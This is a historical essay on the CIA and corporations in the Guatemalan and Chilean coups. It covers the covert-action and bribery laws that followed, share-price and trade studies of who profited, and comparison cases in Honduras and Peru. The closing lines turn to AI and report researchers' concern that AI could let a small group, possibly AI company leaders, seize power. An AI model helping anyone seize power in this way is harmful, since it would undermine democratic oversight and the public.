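Congress was already worried about graymail. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee heard that fear of disclosure had blocked cases of drug trafficking and perjury before Congress, and perhaps one of murder. Philip Heymann, an assistant attorney general, warned that officials and private people with access to secrets appeared to have "a broad de facto immunity from prosecution".

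On 15 October 1980 Congress enacted the Classified Information Procedures Act. The House Judiciary Committee's *Classified Information Criminal Trial Procedures Act* (1980), its report on an earlier version of the bill, cites the Berrellez case as a reason for the law. Under the act, a defendant must tell the government before trial which classified information he expects to use. The judge then decides, in a closed hearing if necessary, which of it is relevant and admissible. The government can offer a summary or an admission in place of a secret document, but the judge may accept it only if it leaves the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".

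The act would have helped the prosecutors by giving them much of what Robinson had refused them. They would have known before choosing a jury what classified information a trial would reveal. But the act probably would not have produced a conviction. If a judge had ruled that Berrellez needed to show the CIA's part in his testimony, and that no summary would be enough, the government would still have had to choose between disclosing the files and dropping the charges. The House committee acknowledged that no law could remove this choice entirely.

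Secrecy later ended a prosecution in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and helped to fund Nicaraguan rebels after Congress had restricted aid to them. Prosecutors charged Joseph Fernandez, the CIA's former chief in Costa Rica. In November 1989 a judge dismissed the case because the attorney general had forbidden the release of secrets essential to the defense, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran-Contra Case Against Key CIA Official Dismissed* (1989).

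### Was anyone punished for the acts themselves?

Chilean courts convicted General Roberto Viaux and others over the killing of General Schneider. No American faced charges for the killing, the payments to Alessandri or the coup in Guatemala. Schneider's sons sued Kissinger in Washington in 2001, but the courts dismissed the case as a political question for the other branches of government. The Justice Department sued United Fruit in 1954, but over its banana business.

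Part of the reason is that much of what the companies did was not clearly a crime. In 1970 no American statute plainly forbade a company to give money to a foreign candidate. Arming rebels was different, because American law had prohibited private military expeditions against countries at peace with the United States since the 1790s. But a prosecutor would have needed great courage to bring such a case in 1952 over a plan the CIA director had approved.

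Prosecutors handled foreign bribery in a similar way. While Robinson was hearing the Berrellez case, the electrical company Westinghouse offered to plead guilty in a case over a payment to a foreign official. The 30 counts were for making false statements to American agencies that had financed its projects. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates publicly traded companies, accused ITT itself of paying millions of dollars in foreign bribes and altering its books to hide them, according to The News Journal. Congress had to pass new laws before the payments or the secret operations themselves became a legal issue.

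### Three new rules

Congress passed the first of these laws, the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, in December 1974, less than four months after Hersh's story. Until then, few people in Congress heard about covert action in any detail. The Congressional Research Service (2019) quotes observers who described early notifications as oral, often cursory, and limited to senior committee members and one or two of their staff. Hughes-Ryan barred the CIA from spending money on operations abroad, other than intelligence gathering, unless the president had found each one important to national security and reported it to the relevant committees. A president who gave an order like Nixon's of September 1970 without telling Congress would now be breaking the law.

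The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 prohibits companies from corruptly giving anything of value to a foreign official, party or candidate to win or keep business. The Justice Department soon predicted that the act would lead to more graymail, in which defendants threaten to reveal state secrets if they are prosecuted, since companies that pay foreign politicians may also have dealings with intelligence agencies.

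Congress passed the current covert action statute in 1991 in response to Iran-Contra. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. § 3093) requires the president to approve each operation in a written "finding" and prohibits retroactive approval. A finding cannot authorise anything that violates the Constitution or an American statute.

The president must normally report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances he can limit the report to eight congressional leaders. If he gives no advance notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why. The committees do not get a vote, and the statute still permits a wide range of operations. In late 2025, according to the National Security Archive, President Trump authorised CIA operations in Venezuela aimed at removing its government.

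The finding must state whether any outside party, such as a company, will fund the operation, take a significant part in it or carry it out for the government. It does not have to name the party, although the committees can ask for the details. Government contractors do not count as outside parties, so the requirement would not cover a company that joined an operation under a CIA contract, even if the company had as much at stake as ITT did in Chile.

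The other clause bans any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". This would cover a secret CIA effort to change what an American magazine printed about Chile. If the agency planted a false story in a foreign newspaper and American papers copied it, the ban probably would not apply unless the agency had intended them to copy it.

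### Geneen's offer today

If a company chairman again offered the CIA a million dollars to keep a foreign candidate out of office, the offer would still be lawful. The CIA could accept it, but only if the president signed a finding that disclosed the outside funding. Federal law also bars intelligence agencies from spending money that Congress has not appropriated unless they report the activity to the congressional intelligence committees under agreed procedures. Officials turned down such an offer in 1964, and they might be warier now that they would have to tell members of Congress about it.

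What ITT and the CIA actually did in 1970 would be riskier. The CIA helped ITT make secret payments, which looks like covert action under the statute because government officers were helping to influence an election and hiding their part in it. That would be illegal without a presidential finding. If the CIA had only listened to Geneen and let him find his own way to pay Alessandri, there would arguably have been no government operation to report.

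ITT would also risk prosecution under the bribery law, because Alessandri was a candidate and the company wanted to keep its telephone business. But prosecutors would have to prove that it paid corruptly to influence an official decision, for example in return for a promise about the terms of nationalisation. A donation from a company that simply preferred one candidate would be much harder to prosecute under American law, even if the country holding the election had banned foreign donations. A presidential finding would not protect ITT if it did pay a bribe, since the president cannot authorise a breach of the statute, but the company's lawyers could still demand the CIA's files at trial.

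Corcoran's 1952 approach would meet many of the same obstacles today. The president would have to disclose in a finding, as outside funding, the business money that the CIA wanted for the rebels that year, and the businesses could not lawfully arm an expedition by themselves.

Most of the companies' other activities would remain legal. A firm can lobby Congress and the White House for action against a foreign government, as ITT did in October 1971. It can also stop investing in a country. It can tell the CIA what its staff see there, because the statute's definition of covert action excludes intelligence gathering. The ban on influencing American opinion applies only to the government's operations, so United Fruit could still run the same press campaign as long as the CIA was not involved.

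## Who gained from the coups, and who paid?

Shareholders of the expropriated companies gained from the coups, and people who knew government secrets may have bought shares early. United Fruit got its land back but still declined. Chile's military government agreed to pay ITT most of what the company said its telephone business there was worth. Guatemalans and Chileans lost their land, their freedom and their lives as a result of the coups.

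### How the share price study worked

The best evidence on shareholders comes from *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011), which tests whether share prices moved when governments secretly decided to overthrow foreign leaders. It covers cases in which the CIA had tried to change a regime, the planning papers were public, and the targeted government had expropriated a publicly traded company. Iran, Guatemala, the Congo, Cuba and Chile qualified, giving a sample of eighteen companies. United Fruit and ITT each appear twice because Cuba took their property too.

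In the study, a secret authorisation is a day when the head of a government, ministry or intelligence agency approved a coup, or when officials set aside at least $1 million for one. Decisions to cancel an operation count as negative authorisations. The economists found 22 such dates, including the day in January 1961 when the Congolese prime minister Patrice Lumumba was secretly killed. The public did not learn of his death for almost a month.

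A company's exposure is the value of the property it lost divided by its stock market value before the hostile government took office. Anaconda's exposure in Chile was 67 percent and Kennecott's was 16 percent. United Fruit's exposure in Guatemala was about 15 percent. ITT was so large that its exposure in Chile was only 4 percent.

An abnormal return is the part of a share's price change that the movement of the whole market does not explain. The economists estimated it with this equation:

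R = βX + γE + ε

R is the share's return on one day. X stands for four factors that move many shares at once: the overall market, and the differences in return between small and large companies, cheap and expensive ones, and those whose shares had recently done well and badly. β measures how closely the share usually follows each factor, and ε is the unexplained remainder. E equals the company's exposure for a few days from each authorisation, and zero on other days. γ is therefore the daily abnormal return of a hypothetical company that had lost everything. Multiplying it by the number of days gives the total effect.

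Slate, reporting on an earlier draft of the study, wrote that United Fruit's shares, for example, rose 3.8 percent in the week Eisenhower gave the Guatemalan operation full approval. The market was flat that week, so the abnormal return was also 3.8 percent, leaving aside the other three factors. United Fruit usually moved about three quarters as much as the market, so if the market had risen by 1 percent, 0.75 points of the company's rise would have been ordinary and about 3 points abnormal. Dividing the actual 3.8 percent by the company's exposure of 0.148 gives roughly 26 percent, the rise one would expect if Guatemala had taken everything the company owned.

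### What happened to share prices

On average, a fully nationalised company would have gained 9.4 percent in the four days from a secret authorisation, and 13.4 percent in sixteen. The companies in the study had lost only part of their property, so their actual four-day gain averaged about 1.6 percent.

| Country | Companies | Secret decisions | Four-day effect | First day of the new government |
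|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Anglo-Iranian Oil | 3 | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Guatemala | United Fruit | 4 | 16.5% | 22.7% |
| Congo | Union Minière | 5 | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Cuba | 11 firms | 6 | −1.4% | −5.5% (day the invasion failed) |
| Chile | 6 firms | 4 | 1.7% | 6.1% |

All the percentages are for a hypothetical company that had lost everything. Of the four-day effects, only those for Guatemala and Iran are statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

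In the four successful cases, about three quarters of the total gain in share prices came after the secret decisions and a quarter when the government fell. Prices also reacted to operations that never went ahead. When officials cancelled one, the shares of a fully exposed company fell by 11.7 percent in four days.

The Guatemalan result implies that United Fruit gained about 2.4 percent after each authorisation. The company was worth $531 million before Árbenz took office, so the gain was about $13 million, slightly more than the $11.5 million at which it unofficially valued its Tiquisate land in 1953. Over the whole period of the invasion, however, its shares fell, more likely because the invasion had stalled and investors thought it would fail than because of the junta that replaced Árbenz. Dube and colleagues attribute the fall to the junta, which did not support returning the land, but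 the shares rose sharply on the junta's first day.

In Chile, share prices barely moved after the secret decisions but rose on the day of the coup. Copper accounted for most of the rise. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anaconda's shares rose by about 4 percent, partly because of the coup. ITT had so little exposure to Chile that the study implies a gain of only a quarter of one percent, or about $7 million for a company worth $2.6 billion. The economists calculate that 55 percent of the Chilean gain came before the coup, but this figure comes from compounding a small effect they cannot distinguish from zero.

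The Cuban operations had no effect on share prices beforehand. American hostility to Fidel Castro was so public that traders may have learned nothing new from a secret approval. They may also have expected the Bay of Pigs invasion to fail, though some must have hoped it would succeed, because the shares dropped when it collapsed.

### Did secrets leak, and who traded on them?

Leaks are the most natural explanation for these results. Share prices did not rise before the decisions, and they kept rising for about two weeks afterwards, as they would if news were spreading slowly. The effect disappeared when the economists moved every date forward or back by between five and forty days. It also disappeared when they replaced each company with a similar one that had lost nothing, such as the grocery chain Kroger for United Fruit. The effect grew to 12.5 percent when they dropped every day on which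 the New York Times had mentioned the country and its leader.

A leak in Guatemala would hardly be surprising, because United Fruit's lobbyist and Nicaragua's ruling family knew about the 1952 plot. The Guatemalan government had also exposed much of the later plot before it received final approval in April 1954.

Dube and colleagues say they cannot identify who bought the shares. According to Slate, they asked the Securities and Exchange Commission for the trading records but could not get them. Slate suggested that the Dulles or Cabot families might have profited, but gave no evidence that any of them traded. An official, a company manager, a foreign diplomat or one of their friends could have started the buying, and other traders could have followed the price without knowing why it was rising. Dube and colleagues also say they cannot show that the companies' potential gains decided American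 policy.

### How much can 22 dates prove?

Because there were only 22 dates, the economists designed tests for small samples. They compared the return after each decision with returns from a period before the trouble began. Eighteen of the 22 were above the earlier median, which would happen by chance about once in 300 times. Eight were in the top tenth of the earlier returns, when about two would be expected by chance. For Guatemala alone, three of the four were in the top tenth. For Chile, three of four were above the median, which would happen by chance about a third of the time.

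But nearly all of the effect comes from three companies and twelve dates, in Iran, Guatemala and the Congo, and some of the other dates are doubtful. Three of the four Chilean "authorisations" were 40 Committee grants to opposition parties, media and private groups rather than funding for a coup. Only Nixon's order of 15 September 1970 was an authorisation in the usual sense. This might explain why share prices did not react in the Chilean case.

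The Guatemalan dates have problems too. The study dates the CIA director's approval of PBFORTUNE to 18 August 1952, but the agency's own chronology from that October puts his decisions on 12 August and 9 September. The study also leaves out the Eisenhower administration's authorisation of PBSUCCESS in August 1953 and starts with the CIA director's approval of the plan that December. Wrong dates usually hide a real effect rather than create a false one, but with four dates, either could happen by chance.

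The study also seems to overstate United Fruit's exposure. Its appendix adds $29.5 million for railways and tramways in Guatemala, but a few lines earlier it gives that same figure as the value of the company's lines in all countries. The economists calculate that only 13.7 percent of those lines were in Guatemala, and Árbenz had not nationalised them. Correcting this would cut the exposure to about 9 percent. The company's actual gain would still be 2.4 percent, but the estimated gain for a fully nationalised company would rise from 16.5 percent to about 26 percent.

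The general finding is still fairly convincing. Prices rose after secret decisions more often than chance would easily explain, and they fell when officials cancelled operations. The exact percentages for single countries are much less reliable.

### United Fruit after the coup

United Fruit told its shareholders that the overthrow of Árbenz was "a decidedly favorable development", although the coup had stopped shipments from Guatemala for about three weeks. Castillo Armas returned the company's land, despite the rebels' earlier doubts.

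The Justice Department filed its long-delayed antitrust suit against United Fruit in July 1954, within days of Árbenz's resignation. United Fruit settled in 1958, agreeing to set up a competitor out of its own assets and to sell its shares in Guatemala's main railway. The company thereby lost much of the control over transport that Árbenz had tried to break by building a highway.

Investors had already lost confidence. According to figures in Dube and colleagues' study, United Fruit's market value fell 43 percent, from $531 million shortly before Árbenz took office to $303 million shortly before Castro did. American share prices overall more than doubled over roughly the same years. Cuba then took property worth about $59 million, nearly a fifth of the company's remaining value. In 1970 United Fruit merged into a new company, United Brands, which sold the Guatemalan plantations to Del Monte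 two years later. The company survives as Chiquita.

The Guatemalan coup saved United Fruit's reserve land but not its position in the banana trade. Investors who bought on a tip and sold quickly probably did better than those who kept their shares.

### ITT's insurance claim

ITT had insured its Chilean telephone company with the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), a US government-owned company that covered American investors against expropriation, war and currency controls. On 8 October 1971, nine days after Chile took control of the telephone company, ITT claimed $92.5 million. OPIC refused to pay on 9 April 1973, a week after Geneen testified to the Senate.

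OPIC had been following the hearings. Five days before the refusal, the CIA wrote to OPIC's president about William Broe's testimony, explaining that it had agreed to let Broe discuss only his contacts with ITT's staff (Houston, 1973, *Letter to Bradford Mills from Lawrence R. Houston re Chilean Election*).

ITT's critics argued that taxpayers should not have to cover the company's loss because ITT had provoked it. This is hard to accept for the takeover itself, because Allende had long promised to nationalise major industries and Chile seized control of the telephone company six months before newspapers published ITT's memos. The argument is stronger for Allende's request to Congress in May 1972 to expropriate the telephone company outright, which came after the memos appeared, although ITT had lost control of it by then.

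The dispute went to arbitration. According to the summary in *International Telephone and Telegraph Corporation Sud America v. Overseas Private Investment Corporation* (1983), the issues included whether ITT had broken its insurance contract by trying to help a presidential candidate and by urging Washington to put pressure on Chile. The arbitrators ruled for ITT on 4 November 1974.

The arbitrators' notes, in *International Telephone and Telegraph Corporation, Sud America Overseas Private Investment Corporation* (1974), suggest how they answered the political objections. They found no sign that the CIA had told ITT that its talks with the agency were improper, and noted that the agency had kept in touch with the company. OPIC's president had never told insured companies that they could not lobby the American government. The arbitrators also thought ITT's requests were at least partly consistent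 with the aims of a 1961 foreign aid law, which referred to the danger of communist domination. ITT's closeness to the government therefore helped it collect on a government insurance policy.

The arbitrators lacked important evidence. They noted that the CIA had refused ITT's money, but ITT's payments to Allende's opponents, made with the agency's advice, became public only thirteen months later. Prosecutors also later accused witnesses including Gerrity and Berrellez of lying. The arbitrators might have ruled for ITT anyway, since the payments had not caused the takeover. But the contracts required ITT to disclose facts that mattered to its claim, so OPIC would have had a much stronger argument with this evidence.

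Senator Church asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to look into OPIC's handling of the case. GAO replied in *Management Of Investment Insurance, Loan Guarantees, And Claim Payments* that OPIC had not let GAO's auditors see the file.

### The settlement with the military government

The junta kept ITT's telephone company and formally expropriated ITT's 70 percent share in December 1974, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Chile Formally Takes ITT Stake In Phone Firm* (1974). ITT welcomed this as a legal step towards payment. Dube and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that companies always recovered their property after a successful coup, though ITT did get compensation.

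Chile agreed to pay well over $100 million for ITT's shares and loans, much closer to the company's valuation of $153 million than to the $24 million Allende's government had proposed. Sobel (2023), in *ITT Actions Cause Suspicion of Involvement in a Chilean Coup*, puts the government's April 1971 offer even lower, at about $13 million.

Chile paid ITT partly in promissory notes. Dow Jones News Service's *ITT Settles Chile Claims with OPIC* reported that OPIC bought some of these notes from ITT, guaranteed others, and agreed to return the premiums ITT had paid since the expropriation. The American government, through OPIC, thus took on much of the risk that Chile would not pay.

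By compensating American companies, the settlement also saved money for the U.S. government, which insured investments abroad through OPIC. GAO found that in June 1973 OPIC had $142.5 million in reserve against possible payments of $394 million, nearly all of them connected with Chile. Anaconda alone was disputing OPIC's refusal of claims for about $154 million. If OPIC had lost these cases, it might have had to ask Congress for money.

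In July 1977, Bill Goodfellow of the Center for International Policy, a research group, warned a hearing about the "identity of interest" that OPIC created between the American government and multinational companies (Multinational Monitor, 1978). Geneen had appealed to that shared interest when he asked Broe for help in July 1970.

### The damage to ITT's name

ITT's reputation suffered more than its finances. Sobel, who also wrote a history of the company with its cooperation, says it came to look like a "rogue elephant". Bombs went off at its offices in Rome, Zurich and Madrid. *The Sovereign State of ITT*, a hostile book by the British journalist Anthony Sampson, became a bestseller in 1973. In 1978 the Securities and Exchange Commission's head of enforcement accused the company of spending $8.7 million on illegal activities in Chile and other countries between 1970 and 1975. ITT replied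 that the payments had been legal in the countries where it made them.

Documents in Multinational Monitor's *ITT Spying on the Home Front* show that in 1974 and 1975 ITT monitored American groups that opposed the Chilean junta. An ITT source photographed and described attendees at one conference in Illinois. ITT's security department wrote a report, and the company lent its papers to the FBI. ITT said that it was only tracking plans for a boycott and that no executive had authorised anyone to infiltrate political groups.

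### The human cost

In Guatemala, peasants were the first to lose, because Castillo Armas's government reversed most of the land reform. United Fruit recovered its reserve land in that reversal, so some poor families lost the land that the company regained.

Guatemala's civil war lasted from 1960 to 1996. The country's truth commission, the Commission for Historical Clarification, estimated in 1999 that more than 200,000 people had been killed or had disappeared. It attributed 93 percent of the abuses it documented to the army and other state forces, and 3 percent to the guerrillas. Most of the victims it identified were Maya, and it concluded that the state had committed acts of genocide against Maya groups in the early 1980s.

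It is hard to say how much of this follows from the 1954 coup. The worst massacres came almost thirty years later, under military rulers who made their own decisions. But the commission found that opportunities for political expression shrank quickly after Árbenz fell. People who wanted land reform could no longer get it by voting, as they had in 1950, and some of them eventually took up arms.

The link is much more direct in Chile, because the officers who seized power in 1973 began killing and torturing people at once. General Pinochet ruled until 1990. Chile's official investigations, which began with the Rettig Commission's report in 1991, have counted about 3,200 people killed or disappeared for political reasons. The Valech Commission and its successor recognised more than 38,000 survivors of political imprisonment and torture. These figures include only the cases that the commissions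 could confirm, and some survivors never came forward.

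## When does a government act on a company's wishes?

United Fruit and ITT both gained something from the coups, but a government can benefit a company without acting at its request. Dividing each case into two episodes helps in judging how much the companies' wishes mattered.

| | Guatemala 1952 | Guatemala 1954 | Chile 1970 | Chile 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pressed for action | United Fruit's lobbyist, though the CIA was already holding meetings on Guatemala | The CIA, reviving the 1952 plot | Edwards and Kendall, though officials had been studying a coup since August | Chilean officers |
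| Who decided | The CIA's director, until the State Department stopped him | The Eisenhower administration | Nixon | Chilean officers |
| Who paid | The CIA supplied arms and wanted business "clients" to pay | The CIA | The CIA; ITT had paid Allende's election opponents | The armed forces used their own troops; the CIA had paid the opposition |
| Who carried it out | Nobody | Exiles, CIA aircraft and finally Guatemalan officers | Chilean officers, who failed | The Chilean armed forces |
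| What the company wanted and did not get | Lasting CIA help for the rebels | A commitment from the rebels to return its land | A government willing to spend its money | An embargo and a halt to aid already promised |
| Officials' own reason | Communists in Guatemalan politics | The same, and the land reform | A Marxist president | The same |

Officials had their own reasons to act in every episode, so we can't tell from the outcome alone whose wishes they were following. Their refusals are more informative. They turned down company money in 1964 and again in 1970. Charles Meyer scolded Anaconda for proposing "gross intervention" five months before Nixon ordered a coup in Chile. Tracy Barnes complained about United Fruit's compensation claim two weeks before the invasion of Guatemala.

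Both companies had the most success with officials who already tended to agree with them. Corcoran failed to persuade the State Department in 1950. Two years later he found a CIA director who was "much interested" in the Guatemalan rebels, according to the department's published chronology.

### Officials' goals and owners' goals

In *Defending the National Interest* (1978), the political scientist Stephen Krasner studied disputes over American investments in foreign raw materials. He based his general argument on cases in which officials and companies disagreed, reasoning that almost any theory can explain the result when they want the same thing.

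Krasner concluded that the White House and the State Department had their own goals and often overrode companies to pursue them. He argued that after 1945, presidents used force or covert action mainly when they feared communism. They sometimes spent far more fighting it than any threatened investment was worth, most of all in Vietnam.

The economic historian Noel Maurer, in *The Empire Trap* (2013), gives owners a larger role. He argues that American investors repeatedly drew their government into protecting their property abroad. Each step required little of the government at first, but it tied American policy more closely to the investors' goals and made it harder to withdraw. In his account, presidents could stop intervening only when international arbitration gave them a respectable excuse.

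United Fruit's early history in Guatemala fits Maurer's account well. The embassy agreed to help with a labor dispute in the 1940s, and within a few years American diplomats were judging the Guatemalan government partly by how it treated United Fruit. Krasner's argument better explains 1954, when Eisenhower was ready to take the company to court just before the invasion.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because each is strongest on a different question. Washington often supported owners who wanted compensation, as it did for United Fruit and the copper companies. Overthrowing a government was a much bigger step, and in Guatemala and Chile officials took it because they feared communism. But a company's complaints could add to that fear, so an official might sincerely believe he was fighting communism while relying on a view of the country that the company had helped to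 form.

### Did American companies gain from CIA interventions?

Berger, Easterly and colleagues (2013), in *Commercial Imperialism?*, measured how a country's trade changed after the CIA installed its leader or secretly helped keep him in power. They covered 166 countries between 1947 and 1989. Of these, 51 had such leaders at some point, typically for 21 years in total.

In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

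ln(M/Y) = a + c + βU + controls + ε

M is a country's imports from the United States in a given year, and Y is its national income. U equals one in years when the CIA had installed or was supporting the country's leader, and zero otherwise. The term a stands for whatever affected every country that year, c for the country's permanent features, and ε for what remains unexplained. The controls include income per head, distance, Soviet interventions and whether the country was a democracy. β therefore compares a country's years under a CIA-backed leader with its other years.

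The economists found that β was 0.293, which they read as a rise of about 29 percent in the share of income a country spent on American goods. The exact figure is 34 percent, because the equation uses logarithms. A country that had been spending 6 percent of its income on American goods would now spend about 8 percent. Its total imports did not change, so American goods were replacing those from other countries. It did not sell measurably more to the United States.

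They then tested three other explanations.

| Rival explanation | What it predicts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with the United States became cheaper | Imports rise most in goods that American firms make competitively | Imports rose most in goods where American firms were weak |
| The new leaders favoured the West in general | Imports from other Western countries rise too | No clear rise in imports from other Western countries |
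| American aid and loans paid for the goods | The effect disappears after allowing for aid and loans | At most 16 percent of the effect disappears |

The best remaining explanation is that the new governments bought American goods themselves. The effect was larger in countries where the government accounted for more of the economy and in industries that sell a lot to governments. It was close to zero for a hypothetical country with no government spending.

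The economists could count only official aid, so secret CIA money might explain part of the rise. When they looked only at changes from one year to the next, the estimate fell to 0.085 and was no longer statistically significant. They argue that this method understates the effect because interventions usually began or ended partway through a year.

They also describe the Chilean coup of 1973 as the CIA's work, although the Church Committee found no evidence of direct covert American involvement. This probably matters little for the estimate, because years of covert support also count, and they record the CIA as backing Pinochet until 1988.

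A more important limit is that the companies that gained were selling goods to these countries. United Fruit instead grew bananas in Guatemala and shipped them to the United States. The study found no clear rise in that kind of trade, and no sign that American companies invested more after an intervention. The trade figures are not evidence about the owners of seized property, who had their own reasons to hope for a coup, as the share price study found.

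Berger and colleagues accept the usual view among historians that fear of communism was the main motive for the interventions, with nationalisation a lesser one. They do not claim that the exporters caused the interventions. They think American firms probably lobbied Washington to use its new influence, though they could not observe the lobbying. American companies could thus profit from a coup that officials had wanted for other reasons.

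### Honduras in 1911: a coup without Washington

Samuel Zemurray, who ran United Fruit when it hired Bernays, had helped bring down a government long before, against Washington's wishes. In 1910 he was a banana trader in Honduras with his own new firm, the Cuyamel Fruit Company. President Miguel Dávila had just given a rival firm a railway concession that banned any competing line within twenty kilometres. According to the Library of Congress's Country Studies, this angered Zemurray, who had already helped finance an invasion against Dávila in 1908.

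The Taft administration instead wanted New York bankers led by J.P. Morgan to refinance Honduras's debt of more than $120 million, most of it owed to British lenders, with the American government controlling the country's customs revenue. It thought the debt was making Honduras unstable. Taft cited "weighty considerations of national and international policy" in favour of the treaty that would put the plan into effect. Dávila submitted the treaty to the Honduran legislature in January 1911, and the legislature rejected it by 33 votes to 5.

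Zemurray was by then backing Manuel Bonilla, a former president of Honduras. Time's *United Fruit Obeys* describes the rebels arriving in Mississippi on Zemurray's yacht one cold night in December 1910. Zemurray left his coat on Bonilla's shoulders and said that since he had "shot the roll" on him, he might as well shoot the coat too. *Time* published this story after Zemurray had become famous, and it may be embellished. *The ousting of the president of Honduras, 1911*, a popular account, adds that Zemurray hired the American mercenary Lee Christmas to organise the plot, and that Christmas had to slip away from Secret Service agents in New Orleans.

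American officials tried to stop the rebels. A newspaper report from the time, *Can't Fool With Americans*, describes a US Navy cruiser seizing their ship, the *Hornet*, after Bonilla had defied its commander for two hours. According to *General Bonilla Indicted*, a federal grand jury in New Orleans charged Bonilla, Christmas and two other men, but not Zemurray, with breaking the neutrality laws.

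The uprising succeeded anyway. The United States brought both sides to a peace conference on a warship, Dávila resigned, and the American mediator chose a provisional president. Bonilla won the election of 1912, and by then Washington had accepted him. In April 1911 Secretary of State Philander Knox (1911) wrote in *The Secretary of State to the American Minister* that Taft had told prosecutors to drop the charge against Bonilla. The charges against the Americans would stand, because the government meant to show "even greater vigilance" against such expeditions.

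Zemurray, his rival and Morgan's bankers all wanted different things from Honduras, so American companies there had no one common interest for Washington to serve. In 1917 Zemurray's firm and United Fruit backed opposite sides in a border dispute that nearly led to war between Honduras and Guatemala, and American diplomats had to calm it down.

Zemurray could act without Washington in 1911 because a ship, some mercenaries and a former president were nearly enough to change the government of Honduras. In Guatemala in the 1950s, the exiles could not beat the army even with CIA aircraft. No fruit company could have hired a force to defeat that army, which helps explain why United Fruit's lobbyist went to the CIA.

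### Peru in 1968: an expropriation without an American coup

In Peru, by contrast, an American company lost its property and the United States did not overthrow the government. On 3 October 1968 the Peruvian armed forces deposed President Fernando Belaúnde. Six days later their leader, General Juan Velasco, announced that he was nationalising the oil resources of the International Petroleum Company (IPC), a subsidiary of Standard Oil of New Jersey. According to *The United States Congress and the Peruvian Revolution, 1968-1975*, he presented this as an affirmation of national sovereignty.

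The Hickenlooper Amendment, which Congress had passed in 1962, seemed to leave the president little choice but to cut off aid to a country that took American property without fair compensation. ADST's *An Expropriation Saga in Peru* (2020), from an oral history archive of American diplomats, reports that during the long negotiations under Belaúnde, the embassy in Peru was reluctant to use this threat because it feared damaging relations. In March 1969 American intelligence agencies predicted that Velasco would almost certainly not meet the law's requirements on compensation, according to the U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate 97–69* (1969).

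The company itself then asked for restraint. In July 1969, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger (1969) told Nixon that officials of IPC and Standard Oil thought the law's six-month limit was too short for such a complicated dispute and wanted him to defer the penalty. They did not want to go to the Peruvian courts, but would listen if other companies proposed to buy them out. Nixon wrote on the memo that one of his aides should know about this, "so that he can cool off Congressional critics of deferral".

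Fourteen months later, Nixon ordered a coup in Chile to stop Allende, who had not yet taken office or seized any American property. The companies' losses cannot explain why Nixon treated the two countries differently. Peru's Velasco was a nationalist general, while Allende was a Marxist whose coalition included the Communist party, and Nixon's advisers were afraid that other countries would follow his example. A coup in Peru also faced a practical obstacle, because the CIA had looked to the army to remove the president in both Guatemala and Chile, and the army already governed Peru.

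Krasner's argument about force fits Peru better than a simple account of company influence does. But as far as the documents show, Standard Oil did not ask for a coup, so Peru is not a case of officials refusing such a request. The company wanted a deal, which a hostile policy might have prevented.

### Requests that came to nothing

The coups in Guatemala and Chile are famous because they succeeded. A reader who knows only such cases will overestimate how often companies get what they ask for. Suppose a hundred companies asked Washington to remove a foreign government and it did so five times. All five cases would involve lobbyists and friendly officials, but the other ninety-five companies might have had equally good lobbyists, so the five cases alone cannot show whether lobbying persuaded Washington to act.

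The statistical studies have a similar limitation. They can estimate what companies gained after Washington acted, but not how likely it was to act. Dube and colleagues looked only at countries where the CIA had tried to change the regime. Berger and colleagues counted an intervention only if it put a leader in power or helped to keep one there. They scored Angola as zero throughout because the side the CIA supported in its civil war never won.

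Failed requests are also harder to find. Historians searched for every meeting Corcoran had about Guatemala because a coup followed. If Árbenz had served out his term, historians would probably never have read the State Department's record of Corcoran's unsuccessful talk with Thomas Mann in 1950. A better test would be to list every expropriation of American property, whether or not a coup followed, and then look for what each owner asked the government to do. Even that would miss requests like ITT's in 1970, which the company made before it had lost anything.

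The surviving records may also understate companies' influence. Some companies may have asked for a coup and got one without leaving a record, and some names in the Guatemalan papers are censored. But the known requests in the two cases do not suggest that Washington was easy to persuade. Officials rejected or ignored most of them, including several from companies with excellent connections.

### What each side supplies

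A company is most useful to officials when it has something they lack, such as local information. Edwards could tell the CIA which Chilean commanders might act, and ITT's publicists sent reports from Santiago. The agency had its own sources in both countries, but company staff met politicians and officers through their ordinary work and had an excuse to ask questions. Their information was biased, since they usually had property to protect.

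Who controls a company's money matters more than how much it gives. According to the Church Committee, the CIA spent under $200,000 on promoting a military coup in Chile from 1963 to 1973. ITT gave Allende's opponents more than that in a single campaign. Officials could easily have matched the sum, but their policy was not to support Alessandri. In 1952, the CIA likewise looked to business "clients" for money. Its chronology records that on 1 August the Guatemalan rebels could probably expect arms but "no financial aid".

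A company can also provide cover, because a businessman has ordinary reasons to move ships, money and people across borders. The CIA found this cover so convincing that it invented a group of private backers for Castillo Armas. But a company with an obvious grievance makes poor cover, so the CIA tried to distance the rebels from United Fruit in 1954.

Companies can also help officials justify their policies. United Fruit's publicists spent years presenting Guatemala as a Communist danger, so the administration did not have to introduce the idea in 1954. Nixon used Standard Oil's views on Peru to defend a policy of restraint against critics in Congress.

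In return, officials offer help that is much harder for a company to find elsewhere. They can supply weapons and aircraft, and decide whether to grant a private expedition an export licence or send the navy to stop it. They can also make promises and threats on behalf of the United States. United Fruit could not have threatened the invasion that Guatemalan officers feared, and no company could have promised Chilean officers that Washington would not shun them after a coup.

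This exchange was most attractive when some officials wanted to act and others resisted. In 1952 the State Department resisted CIA action in Guatemala, and in September 1970 most of Kissinger's staff doubted that a coup in Chile would work.

Companies had less to offer when the government was more united and had its own money. The CIA needed little from United Fruit in 1954, and ITT's requests of October 1971 added almost nothing to what the US government was already doing to Chile's economy.

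## Could an AI company and a security apparatus act together in the same way?

There is no evidence that any AI company has plotted a coup, alone or with government officials. But some researchers think AI could soon let a very small group seize power, and that the leaders of AI companies are among the people best placed to try.

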